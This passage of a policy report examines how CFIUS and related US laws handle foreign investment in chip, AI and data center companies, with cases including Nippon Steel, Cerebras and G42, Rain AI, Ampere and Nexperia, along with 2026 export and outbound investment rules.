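The Ralls ruling had a more lasting effect on how CFIUS treats other companies. Before it, the government typically shared none of the information behind its decisions, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp v CFIUS May Provide a Peek*. CFIUS now sends what lawyers call due process letters, which set out its concerns and, as far as possible, the unclassified information behind them. The Jupiter case was the first real test of these letters in court, according to Freshfields, and they have passed so far.

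The letters can still contain very little detail. If the details come from intelligence, a company may learn that CFIUS is worried about its ties to a foreign government but not which ties. The Ralls decision did not give companies a right to see classified evidence or to have a judge decide whether the threat was real.

### TikTok's unfinished petition

TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, brought the next challenge in November 2020, when they asked the D.C. Circuit to review President Trump's order over Musical.ly. The court put the case on hold before either side had filed its main arguments, while the parties negotiated an alternative to a sale.

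In 2024 Congress passed a separate law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Abdelhady considers the petition moot as a result. Four years of litigation under Section 721 therefore produced no ruling on the order, although the delay benefited ByteDance, which kept the business throughout.

### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

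In December 2023, Nippon Steel of Japan agreed to buy U.S. Steel. The purchase became an election issue in Pennsylvania, where U.S. Steel has its headquarters and the steelworkers' union opposed the sale. In March 2024, long before CFIUS finished its review, President Biden said the company should stay American-owned. Trump also promised to block the deal. CFIUS could not agree on a recommendation, and Biden prohibited the purchase on January 3, 2025.

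Three days later the companies petitioned the D.C. Circuit. They argued that Biden had made up his mind in advance to please the union, and that the CFIUS review had been a formality. U.S. Steel called the order "shameful and corrupt".

The order used the standard statutory wording, but Biden's accompanying statement said more. He wrote of his responsibility to ensure "a strong domestically owned and operated steel industry". Abdelhady saw several legal weaknesses in this:

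- The law requires a finding about the particular buyer, whereas Biden seemed to object to any foreign owner.
- He cited unfair trade, factory closures and job losses, which trade, antitrust and labor laws might address.
- Congress had repeatedly declined to add economic security to Section 721.

Her argument relies on a distinction between a President who uses a power badly, which courts will not review, and one who lacks the power. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, including U.S. Steel's, because Congress had not authorized it. Nippon Steel could have argued that Section 721 gave Biden no authority to preserve American ownership for its own sake.

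The claim would still have been difficult to win. Biden had formally made both required findings, and a court would have had to rely on his press statement to question them. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite the President's hostile public remarks, because the official policy had a plausible security reason. The district court in the Ralls case had also refused to consider whether Obama had exceeded his powers, and Ralls dropped that argument on appeal.

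The D.C. Circuit never had to decide the case. CFIUS extended the deadline for abandoning the deal to June 18, 2025, and in April President Trump ordered a fresh review. On June 13 he allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. They signed it and closed the deal five days later.

The agreement allowing Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel commits the buyer to $11 billion of new investment by 2028 and gives the US government a "golden share", a single share with special veto rights. U.S. Steel needs the President's consent for decisions such as cutting that investment, changing its name, moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or transferring production abroad.

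### Does judicial deference invite political use?

The Nippon Steel case is good evidence for critics who say that secrecy and deference let Presidents use Section 721 for politics. The buyer came from an allied country, both presidential candidates opposed the deal before CFIUS had finished, and the public reasons were largely about ownership and jobs. A different President approved the deal within six months. The new conditions may have reduced a real risk to steel supply, but several of them protect Pennsylvania's economy more directly than national security.

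Defenders of the present system reply that judges are poorly placed to second-guess intelligence. Courts would have to predict whether a buyer might leak a chip process to a foreign military, and the best evidence may come from a source the government cannot expose. A mistaken judge could allow an irreversible transfer. Unlike a judge, the President answers to voters and Congress for such a mistake.

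This is a strong argument against letting courts weigh the threat for themselves. Secrecy alone is a weaker reason to keep courts out, because Section 721 already lets judges read classified evidence in private. Without judging intelligence, they could also check whether the deal was a covered transaction, whether the President made a finding about this buyer, and whether his reasons concerned national security.

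Even that limited review would expose a pretext only if the President was careless. Biden's order was vulnerable because he explained his reasons. The next President could block a deal and publish only the statutory findings, which would leave the public knowing less than before. Congress is better placed to detect a pretext because certain members can request classified briefings, but only after a case is finished, and members who wanted the deal stopped have little reason to complain.

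### What a chip buyer could win

A foreign buyer of an American chip company has these options:

| Claim | Realistic result |
|---|---|
| The government withheld unclassified evidence | Disclosure, a chance to reply and a new decision, which may be the same |
| CFIUS had no power to issue an interim order or condition | Relief from that order, but the President could still block the deal |
| The deal was not a covered transaction, or the President exceeded his authority | Uncertain; no appeals court has ruled |
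| The President misjudged the threat | Nothing, because Section 721 bars the claim |

Lawfare pointed out that Ralls's claim depended on its having closed the purchase before CFIUS began its review. The buyers of Aixtron and Lattice had only contracts, and a contract that depends on CFIUS clearance may not count as protected property. Abdelhady raised the same doubt about Nippon Steel.

The ruling therefore seems to favor buyers who close before CFIUS reviews the deal, which is the opposite of what CFIUS wants. Relying on this would be risky for the buyer of a chip company. Ralls had no duty to file, while many investors in chip companies now do, and a court might be less sympathetic to a buyer who closed illegally by not filing.

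Disclosure helps most when the government has made a factual mistake. If CFIUS believed that a Chinese state fund owned 30 percent of a buyer, but the fund had already sold its stake, the buyer could document the sale. It could do much less to rebut a general concern that its engineers might share know-how with colleagues in China.

A lawsuit can also gain a company time, but this helps an owner more than a bidder. ByteDance could keep running its business while its case was on hold, but a bidder for a chip designer needs the seller to wait. Nippon Steel could wait because U.S. Steel wanted the sale and a new President was about to take office. A Chinese buyer of a chip company could not expect a sympathetic White House or the offer of a golden-share arrangement.

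## Foreign investors in companies that make AI chips

None of the ten presidential orders concerned a company that designs AI accelerators. CFIUS has reviewed foreign investments in such companies, but those cases ended without an order, so outsiders rely on company filings and press reports. Cerebras Systems gave the fullest account because it had to describe its dealings with its main foreign investor when it tried to go public.

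### Cerebras and its largest customer

Cerebras, of Sunnyvale, California, makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into many chips. Each processor is 58 times larger than Nvidia's B200 accelerator. Moving data between separate chips is slow, so Cerebras keeps as much of the work as possible on one piece of silicon.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, bought about 1 percent of Cerebras for $40 million in 2021, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*. It later became Cerebras's main customer. The *Risk Factors* section of Cerebras's September 2024 prospectus reports that G42 accounted for 83 percent of revenue in 2023 and 87 percent, or about $119 million, in the first half of 2024.

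G42 also agreed to buy another $335 million of shares by April 2025, which would give it more than 5 percent of the company. The two companies gave CFIUS voluntary notice of the purchase, according to NBC Miami.

Cerebras needed a license to export its systems to the United Arab Emirates, so a covered investment by G42 would normally have required a filing. Because the companies called their filing "voluntary", they may have believed that G42's stake carried no board seat, no access to technical information and no say in technical decisions.

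### Why a customer's shares raise different risks

A customer that buys an AI computer gets the machine and help with running it. The customer can measure the machine's speed, but has no right to the chip's design files or the results of failed experiments. It also can't normally find out what other customers have ordered.

A shareholder with a board seat or information rights might learn all of this. Cerebras's customers included US national laboratories, and the company had developed some of its technology under research agreements with US government bodies. An investor with influence could also press Cerebras to supply it first when chips were scarce, or to design the next processor around the investor's needs.

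A large customer has influence over a company even without owning shares. If G42 had stopped buying in 2024, Cerebras would have lost most of its income, so Cerebras's managers had good reason to listen to G42. G42 also got computing power from its purchases without needing to own Cerebras. All the systems G42 had bought or ordered were in the United States or due to go there, so they needed no export license.

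Cerebras's later dealings with OpenAI show how much a customer can get by contract. In its 2026 prospectus, Cerebras disclosed that its agreement with OpenAI restricts sales of certain products to some of OpenAI's named competitors. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received a warrant, a right to buy shares later, for up to 33.4 million non-voting shares at almost no cost, which is more shares than G42 had agreed to buy. CFIUS had no role because OpenAI is American. A foreign customer could seek similar sales restrictions in an ordinary supply contract, which CFIUS generally can't review either.

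Under the Defense Department's rule for judging risk, CFIUS should have counted only what the new shares added to G42's existing influence. The shares may have reduced the risk that G42 would ruin its supplier by canceling orders, since as an owner it would lose money. The added risk came from what G42 could learn or decide as an owner, and from the chance that Chinese companies would benefit.

That second concern had a basis in G42's history. AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) reported that G42 had been close to Huawei until it agreed to cut those ties in 2024. Members of Congress had also worried about G42's Chinese investments. Nobody has publicly shown that G42 passed Cerebras technology to China.

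### From voting to non-voting shares

While CFIUS was reviewing the purchase, Cerebras and G42 changed it so that G42 would receive non-voting shares. They argued that this took the deal outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, and in September 2024 they asked to withdraw their notice. The change seems to have come late. In a confidential draft prospectus dated August 29, Cerebras (2024) planned to offer a single class of common stock. The public version a month later added a non-voting class, Class N, for G42.

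The companies' argument was reasonable but incomplete. Giving up votes makes it harder for an investor to control a company, but none of the three rights that make a minority investment reviewable depends on voting. An investor with non-voting shares and a board observer seat would still come under review. The August draft mentions no director chosen by G42, which helps the companies' case, but an investor can also gain access to a company without choosing a director.

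The shares could also be converted into ordinary voting shares. The change would have protected very little if G42 could convert them at any time, but much more if it could do so only when selling them to someone else.

On March 31, 2025, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). NBC Miami reported that Cerebras had obtained clearance, but EnterpriseAM wrote that the switch to non-voting shares had made clearance unnecessary. The difference matters because G42 has safe harbor only if CFIUS cleared the deal.

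If CFIUS or the President had stopped the purchase, G42 might still have kept a financial interest. The two companies had agreed that in that case they would try to find an "economic solution" that reflected what G42 would have paid and received as a shareholder, but they had not decided what form it would take.

Cerebras might have had to compensate G42 if CFIUS refused to approve the share sale, whereas in the takeovers described earlier, the buyer sometimes promised the seller a fee. G42 had agreed to pay $335 million for about 22.9 million shares. At Cerebras's public offering price in May 2026, that many shares would have been worth about $4.2 billion.

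At the end of 2025, eight months after the purchase deadline, Cerebras had no Class N shares outstanding, so G42 did not hold the non-voting shares that the companies had described to CFIUS.

### How long the review delayed the offering

Cerebras filed publicly for its stock market listing in September 2024. The next month, XM's *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay* carried a Reuters report that the company would probably have to wait for CFIUS's review, and the wait lasted six months.

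Cerebras then waited more than a year longer for other reasons. In October 2025 it withdrew its registration, days after raising $1.1 billion privately at a valuation of $8.1 billion (Bloomberg Law, *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration*, 2025). It filed again in April 2026 and sold 30 million shares the following month at $185 each, raising $5.55 billion. CFIUS can account for only about the first six months of the 20-month delay, which did not stop the company from raising money.

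The review also did little to reduce Cerebras's dependence on customers in the Emirates. G42's share of revenue fell from 85 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025, but another 62 percent in 2025 came from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, an Abu Dhabi institution that Cerebras lists as a related party of G42, bringing the combined share to 86 percent. A contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion, announced in January 2026, should reduce that share much more than the CFIUS review did.

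### A Saudi-backed fund leaves Rain AI

Rain AI, a Silicon Valley start-up, designs AI chips that imitate the way the brain works. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was an early backer. In 2022 the company raised $25 million, with Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, as a lead investor.

A year later Prosperity7 had sold its shares. Reuters' *US compels Saudi fund to exit Altman-backed AI chip startup* (2023) repeated a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Biden administration had forced the sale after a CFIUS review. Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm, bought the shares, according to data cited by BNN Bloomberg (2023). Altman, Rain and both funds did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and CFIUS declined to discuss the case.

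No President has issued an order about Rain, so the word "forced" could be misleading. If the report is right, Prosperity7 probably agreed to sell after CFIUS told it that no conditions would be enough, or that the case would otherwise go to the President. Either warning would put strong pressure on an investor without leaving a public record.

CFIUS had less reason to worry about current chip supply at Rain than at Cerebras, because few customers depended on a start-up of Rain's size. But almost all of a young chip company's value is in its engineers and their unfinished ideas. A lead investor often gets a board seat and regular technical briefings, which would expose most of what the company has. It isn't known whether Prosperity7 had such rights.

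The reported concern was again China. Saudi Arabia and China had agreed on a currency swap worth about $7 billion that November, and US officials were examining Middle Eastern funds with Chinese ties more closely. These events explain the political mood but are weak evidence about one fund's stake in a start-up.

### SoftBank buys all of Ampere

Ampere Computing, of Santa Clara, California, designs processors for cloud computing and AI. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to buy all of it for $6.5 billion in cash. Morrison Foerster's *MoFo Advises SoftBank* (2025) listed CFIUS approval among the conditions for closing. The purchase closed on November 25, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Acquisition of Ampere Computing Holdings LLC* (2025), so CFIUS must have approved it, although CFIUS does not disclose whether it imposed conditions of its own.

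| | G42 and Cerebras | Prosperity7 and Rain AI | SoftBank and Ampere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's home | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Japan |
| Investment | $335 million for a stake above 5% | Lead investor in a $25 million round | $6.5 billion for the whole company |
| Target's product | AI accelerators | Experimental AI chips | General processors for cloud and AI |
| Result | Companies changed to non-voting shares; Cerebras announced that CFIUS's issues were resolved | Fund sold its stake, reportedly under pressure | Purchase completed |

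SoftBank acquired every right that had worried CFIUS in the other two cases, including the power to read Ampere's designs and choose its customers. CFIUS evidently gave more weight to who was investing than to the size of the investment.

The cases also differ in ways besides nationality. Ampere makes central processors, the general-purpose chips that run a server, which customers can also buy from much larger companies such as Intel and AMD. SoftBank also controls Arm, the British company whose technology Ampere's processors use, so it already knew a good deal about them. The eight months between signing and closing are weak evidence of how closely CFIUS examined the deal, because it also needed antitrust clearance and the government shut down for six weeks that autumn.

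### What Washington wants from Gulf investors

Emirati investors filed 61 notices with CFIUS from 2023 to 2025, and Saudi investors filed 10. Those figures cover every industry and count a deal again each time it is refiled. Emirati investors also filed 15 of the short declarations and Saudi investors 6, according to CFIUS. Emirati investors filed about four notices for each declaration, a far higher ratio than Japan's in 2025. They seem to expect questions that a short form can't settle. Many are also state-owned, which makes a full investigation more likely.

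The United States has mainly asked these investors to distance themselves from China. The clearest example is G42, which had to remove Huawei from its business and sign a national security agreement with the US government when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, according to AGBI. G42 also agreed to sell its Chinese investments. President Trump's 2025 investment policy made this approach a general rule.

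Washington had influence over G42 in the Microsoft deal because G42 wanted American capital and chips, as it still does. The pressure did not come from CFIUS. CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American companies, and in this deal an American company was buying into an Emirati one. Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026) reported that G42 had held early talks about selling a majority stake to US companies, and that experts saw this as a way to keep its access to advanced chips beyond 2027. One analyst thought Humain, a Saudi AI company, was seeking outside investment for the same reason.

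Majority American ownership could also change how CFIUS treats G42, because a foreign company owned mostly by US nationals may not meet the definition of a foreign entity. But if Emirati owners kept control through special rights, G42 would remain a foreign person, and CFIUS could still review what it bought in the United States.

### Stakes in data centers and AI developers

Data centers interest CFIUS because they store sensitive information from many customers, hold the advanced chips that export controls are meant to keep from adversaries, and can cause wide disruption if they fail, as WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) points out. Foreign control of an existing American data center business is a covered transaction, whatever the size of the business, but minority stakes are more complicated.

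Most data center operators only buy and run restricted accelerators, which does not make them critical technology businesses. A minority stake in an operator could still be reviewable if its site serves as critical infrastructure, for instance at the landing point of an undersea cable, or if the company keeps certain personal data about more than a million people.

The same tests apply to companies that develop AI models:

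| Foreign investment | Can CFIUS review it? |
|---|---|
| Takeover of a US data center operator or AI developer | Yes |
| 5% of an AI developer, with no special rights | Normally no |
| 5% and a board observer at an AI developer that also designs export-controlled chips | Yes |
| 5% and a board observer at a data center where an undersea cable lands | Probably |
| Joint venture in which an American partner contributes a working data center | Yes, if the foreign partner could control that business |
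| New data center on empty land | Only if the site is sensitive, such as land near certain military bases |

The 2024 order over MineOne's land in Wyoming is a loose precedent for the last case, because cryptocurrency mining, like AI, requires buildings full of specialized computers.

At a data center, CFIUS would want to know who can enter the building, who holds administrator passwords and who supplies software updates. Cooling and building-management systems need the same attention, because someone who controls them can shut down the servers without access to the chips. A passive investor without such access poses much less risk than a partner that runs the site. CFIUS could also ask who the tenants are, since a foreign owner might learn which government agencies or AI companies rent space and how much computing power they use.

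An AI developer's most valuable asset may be a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. CFIUS would therefore look at whether an investor could get access to the weights, the training methods or users' conversations, and whether it could influence who can use the model.

CFIUS's power to review a minority investment in an AI developer is less certain. The worldwide export rule of January 2025, which the Commerce Department chose not to enforce, would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, making their developers critical technology businesses. Without such a control, CFIUS would need another basis for reviewing a small stake in a developer, such as its chip designs or its users' personal data. A developer that rents all its computers and keeps little personal information could fall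 outside those categories, however valuable its model.

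## What investment review cannot reach, and which laws can

CFIUS reviews purchases of businesses that operate in the United States. Many of the companies that make AI chips and chipmaking equipment, including TSMC, ASML, Tokyo Electron and the Korean memory makers, are based elsewhere, and their own governments decide who may own them. A rival country can also get chip technology without buying a company, for example by renting chips or hiring engineers. Other US laws, mainly export controls, cover most of these routes.

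### Where CFIUS can act along the supply chain

| Stage | Leading companies | Foreign purchases that CFIUS could review |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | All three |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | Both |
| Chip equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML, Tokyo Electron | The three American companies, and the US operations of ASML and Tokyo Electron |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Intel, and the US operations of TSMC and Samsung |
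| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Micron, and the US operations of the two Korean companies |
| Optical parts | Coherent, Lumentum, Innolight of China | The two American companies |

A foreign company's US operations can matter more than their size suggests. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, a San Diego company that makes light sources for ASML's lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto wafers. A Chinese buyer of ASML would also acquire Cymer, and the President could prohibit that part of the deal, as Obama did with Aixtron's California subsidiary. Without Cymer's light sources, ASML would be worth much less to the buyer.

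TSMC is harder to protect through CFIUS review. CFIUS could review a sale of TSMC's Arizona fabs, but most of the company's advanced production is in Taiwan, and a buyer might give up the Arizona fabs to get the rest.

### Getting the technology without buying a company

| Route | Main US law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips or tools | Export controls | Smugglers can resell goods through third countries |
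| Renting chips abroad | A November 2026 export rule | Small rentals stay below its limit |
| Licensing designs or methods | Export controls on technology | They cover only technology that the government has listed |
| Hiring engineers | Export controls and trade secret law | Engineers can lawfully use their general skills |
| Theft | Criminal law and civil lawsuits | The thief may be out of reach abroad |
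| Building the technology from scratch | Export controls on tools, and limits on American investment | They can delay the work but not forbid it |

Export controls can reach further abroad than CFIUS because they apply to products and technology regardless of who owns the company. The United States has no say in who owns TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, but under the "foreign direct product" rule, TSMC may need a US license to send China an advanced AI chip that it makes with American technology.

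Export controls also apply inside the United States. When an engineer in California explains a controlled process to a Chinese colleague, the law generally treats the conversation as an export to China. Since October 2022, Americans have also needed a license to help Chinese fabs make certain advanced chips, which limits what an American engineer can do for a new employer in China.

These rules are hard to enforce when the information is in someone's memory. A company can sue a former employee who takes its files, and prosecutors can charge someone who steals trade secrets for a foreign government. But California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a foreign-owned rival can usually recruit a toolmaker's engineers there if they leave confidential material behind.

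Export controls already address part of CFIUS's concern that a foreign owner could learn a chip process. They do little about an owner that stops supplying an American customer or tampers with a product. They also do not cover know-how that is not on a control list, such as the small adjustments that make a standard tool more reliable.

### How Congress linked investment review to export controls

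Congress passed FIRRMA and the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 as parts of the same defense bill. Early versions of FIRRMA would also have covered some American investment abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), members of Congress weakened or removed those provisions, partly under pressure from business, and reformed export controls instead.

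CFIUS examines foreign investors in the United States, while the Commerce Department controls technology going abroad. Congress connected the two through the definition of critical technologies. When Commerce adds a chip or a machine to its control list, the American company that makes it can become a TID U.S. business without any change to the CFIUS rules. Investors from countries to which exporting the item requires a license may also have to file with CFIUS.

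Commerce changed its chip rules on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips and related technology to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule exempts customers with American headquarters or an American parent company.

Suppose a fund based in Singapore wants a 12 percent stake and a board observer seat in a California company that designs AI accelerators. Under the country list Commerce was enforcing before November 19, the fund could usually choose whether to file with CFIUS. It must now file, although neither Congress nor CFIUS has changed the investment rules.

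The same rule also formally removed the unenforced January 2025 control on AI model weights, so CFIUS can no longer use that control as a basis for reviewing small foreign stakes in AI developers.

Under this arrangement, CFIUS doesn't have to keep its own list of sensitive technologies, but it depends on Commerce's judgment and speed. Export controls can also change for reasons that have little to do with investors. Commerce added the five countries because it thought chips sent there might be diverted, not because it had found a problem with Singaporean funds.

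### Renting chips in another country

The November rule mainly addresses cloud computing. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most export controls, concluded that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips could therefore rent time on thousands of them in Malaysia. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported growing concern about such rentals in Southeast Asia.

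Under the new rule, a company needs a license to ship advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center will supply a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides each application case by case. The rule does not directly regulate the rental of computing power.

A "large amount" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, an accelerator introduced in 2022, has just under 16,000 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer models. That is a small cluster compared with the tens of thousands of chips that companies use to train leading AI models.

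Morrison Foerster explains that data centers count together toward the limit if they are networked to share resources and balance their workloads as one system. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit just by dividing the work among several buildings. A license may also be needed if a data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive.

Data centers that already supplied this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. If they do not, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns of "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged.

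The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show to users. The exemption protects ordinary business for online shops and social media companies, but data center operators will have to work out what their customers are running. A Chinese company could also rent smaller amounts of computing power at several unconnected sites. That would work poorly for training one very large model but might be enough for experiments or running finished models.

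A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign fabs to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. CFIUS examines much the same thing about investors, but under the BIS rule private companies must do the investigating, and they risk penalties if they ignore warning signs. The overlap may be deliberate. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.

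The license requirement applies only when someone ships or transfers chips outside the United States, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data center. CFIUS could not review the rental either, because a rental contract is not an investment.

### American money in Chinese chip and AI companies

CFIUS reviews only investment coming into the United States. In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to create a program for outbound investment, and the program took effect in January 2025. The Treasury was less concerned about the money than about what often comes with it, such as management help and business contacts.

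Under the outbound program, American investors must decide for themselves whether the rules prohibit an investment, require them to notify the Treasury, or do not apply. Unlike CFIUS, the program does not involve a case-by-case review of each deal's risks. The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That is only about five a month, but the figure leaves out investors who stayed away because of the rules.

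In December 2025 Congress gave the program a firmer legal basis through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). The act lasts seven years and adds a title to the Defense Production Act, which also contains Section 721. It extends the program beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, and adds high-performance computing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered. Stan (2026) reported in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* that Venezuela does not currently meet the Treasury's proposed definition.

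On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed new regulations to carry out the act. The largest change would be to the rules on AI, which now prohibit investments in AI systems with certain uses or above certain levels of training computation, and require notification of some others. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the proposal would prohibit investment in a covered Chinese company that develops any AI system.

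The effects can be seen in the case of an American venture fund that wants to put $5 million into a private start-up in Shanghai. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) supports these results:

| What the start-up develops or makes | Result under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Any AI system, including software agents, robots, drones and self-driving cars | Prohibited |
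| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used beside AI accelerators | Prohibited |
| Radiation-hardened chips | Prohibited |
| Inputs for deep-ultraviolet lithography | Prohibited |
| Optical components and light-based chips for AI data centers | Prohibited |
| Connections between processors in high-performance computers | Notify the Treasury |
| Any other chip, including packaging and testing | Notify the Treasury |
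| Equipment for packaging, testing or making older kinds of chips | Notify the Treasury |

Rhodium Group adds that coverage of compound semiconductors would widen from the fabrication of gallium-based chips to the development of silicon carbide, gallium nitride and similar materials. These materials made Aixtron and Wolfspeed sensitive. The ban on optical components would probably stop the fund from backing a Chinese rival of HieFo, so the government would be protecting the same technology by restricting both inbound and outbound investment.

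An investment that would otherwise only require notification is prohibited if the start-up or one of its affiliates is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. This applies even if the start-up only packages ordinary chips, so the fund would have to check the start-up's affiliates as well as its products.

The Treasury also wants to cover companies that move abroad only on paper. According to Rhodium Group, it had struggled to justify examining an investment by the American firm Benchmark Capital in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved its legal home to Singapore. Under the proposal, the Treasury could consider where a company does its main business and whether a Chinese person can direct its management. An American executive at a foreign fund would have to notify the Treasury personally after knowingly directing a notifiable deal.

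The proposal still excludes a great deal of investment. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, reported that it applies only above $50,000 and excludes purchases of listed shares. An American pension fund could keep buying stock in a large Chinese AI company. Excluding listed shares fits the Treasury's reasoning, because a small shareholder gives the company no advice or contacts. But demand for the shares can still help the company raise money cheaply.

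It is unclear how much the rules will slow Chinese chip and AI companies, which can raise money at home or from investors in countries without similar limits. The Congressional Research Service reports that some American business groups fear losing sales and influence in China to foreign competitors. Rhodium Group expects the U.S. government to press its trading partners to adopt matching rules, which would make the restrictions more effective.

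The public can comment on Treasury's proposed outbound investment rule until December 7, 2026, and the law requires final regulations by March 13, 2027. The existing rules remain in force until then, and the new ones would not apply to past deals, as Wiley notes in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

### How allies protect their own chip companies

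The United States relies on other governments to control who owns the companies CFIUS can't reach. Many now have the legal power to do so. By September 2024, 24 of the European Union's 27 members screened foreign investment. Japan generally requires foreign investors to give notice before buying even 1 percent of a listed company in a sensitive industry, with exemptions for many passive investors. South Korea examined Wise Road's bid for Magnachip under its own technology protection law.

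A law is not enough if the purchase came before it. Britain and the Netherlands both faced this problem with Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker that the Chinese electronics company Wingtech took over in 2019. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that control power and signals in cars and other products. It does not make AI chips, but its disputes show how differently two allies can deal with a Chinese owner already in place.

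In July 2021 Nexperia took full control of Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales, Britain's largest chip factory. Nexperia had owned 14 percent before the deal. Britain's National Security and Investment Act was not yet in force, but once it was, ministers could examine deals completed since November 12, 2020. They opened a review in May 2022 and that November ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of the factory.

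The government gave two main reasons for the order. Newport might return to making compound semiconductors, and the know-how for making them could then leave Britain and weaken the country's capabilities. The site could also give its owner access to the expertise of nearby companies that worked on those materials. The government was therefore acting partly on what the factory might do later, as CFIUS often does.

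The American company Vishay completed its $177 million purchase of the factory in March 2024. Vishay planned to develop silicon carbide chips there, so the compound semiconductor work that had worried ministers could proceed under an owner from an allied country. The factory kept operating throughout the dispute, which lasted almost three years from Nexperia's takeover to the sale.

The Dutch government could not use its investment screening law against Wingtech's earlier takeover of Nexperia, because the law took effect in 2023 and was not retroactive to that deal. On September 30, 2025, the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, instead issued an order under a 1952 law meant to secure essential goods in an emergency. For up to a year, the order let him block or reverse company decisions, such as moving assets or technology abroad, but it did not take away Wingtech's shares.

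Nexperia's European managers also went to a business court in Amsterdam. In early October the court suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. The judges were considering whether he had mismanaged the company, not whether a Chinese owner threatened national security.

American export controls had added to the pressure. Wingtech had been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since December 2024. The day before the Dutch order, Commerce extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, which would have included Nexperia. Court documents show that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to get an exemption. The minister denied acting because of American pressure.

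China responded on October 4 by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its output to China for packaging, so carmakers in several countries soon ran short of parts. Karremans suspended his order on November 19 after talks with the Chinese government. The court's measures remained in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation into the company and kept Zhang suspended.

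Britain succeeded largely because everything it wanted to protect was in one factory in Wales. The Dutch government could restrain Nexperia's management, but China could stop the company from delivering its products. The HieFo and Suirui cases differed in a similar way, though Nexperia had far more customers at risk. Before removing a Chinese owner, a government should therefore find out where the company finishes its products. Reviewing Wingtech's purchase of Nexperia in 2019 would have been much easier than trying to control Nexperia six years later.

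### Should CFIUS review new plants?

Foreign companies can build a business in the United States without buying one. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), President Trump's February 2025 investment policy calls for the government to consider wider authority over these greenfield investments, and the House committee on competition with China has pressed for broader review of Chinese investment. Extending review to greenfield investments generally would probably require legislation, because Section 721 mainly covers purchases of existing businesses and certain kinds of land.

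Supporters argue that CFIUS treats similar risks differently. Suppose a Chinese toolmaker wants American expertise in deposition machines. CFIUS can review its purchase of a California company with 30 engineers, but normally can't review its decision to rent an office across the street and hire the same 30 people. The new office might also let the toolmaker meet American customers, recruit from universities and learn which problems its competitors are trying to solve.

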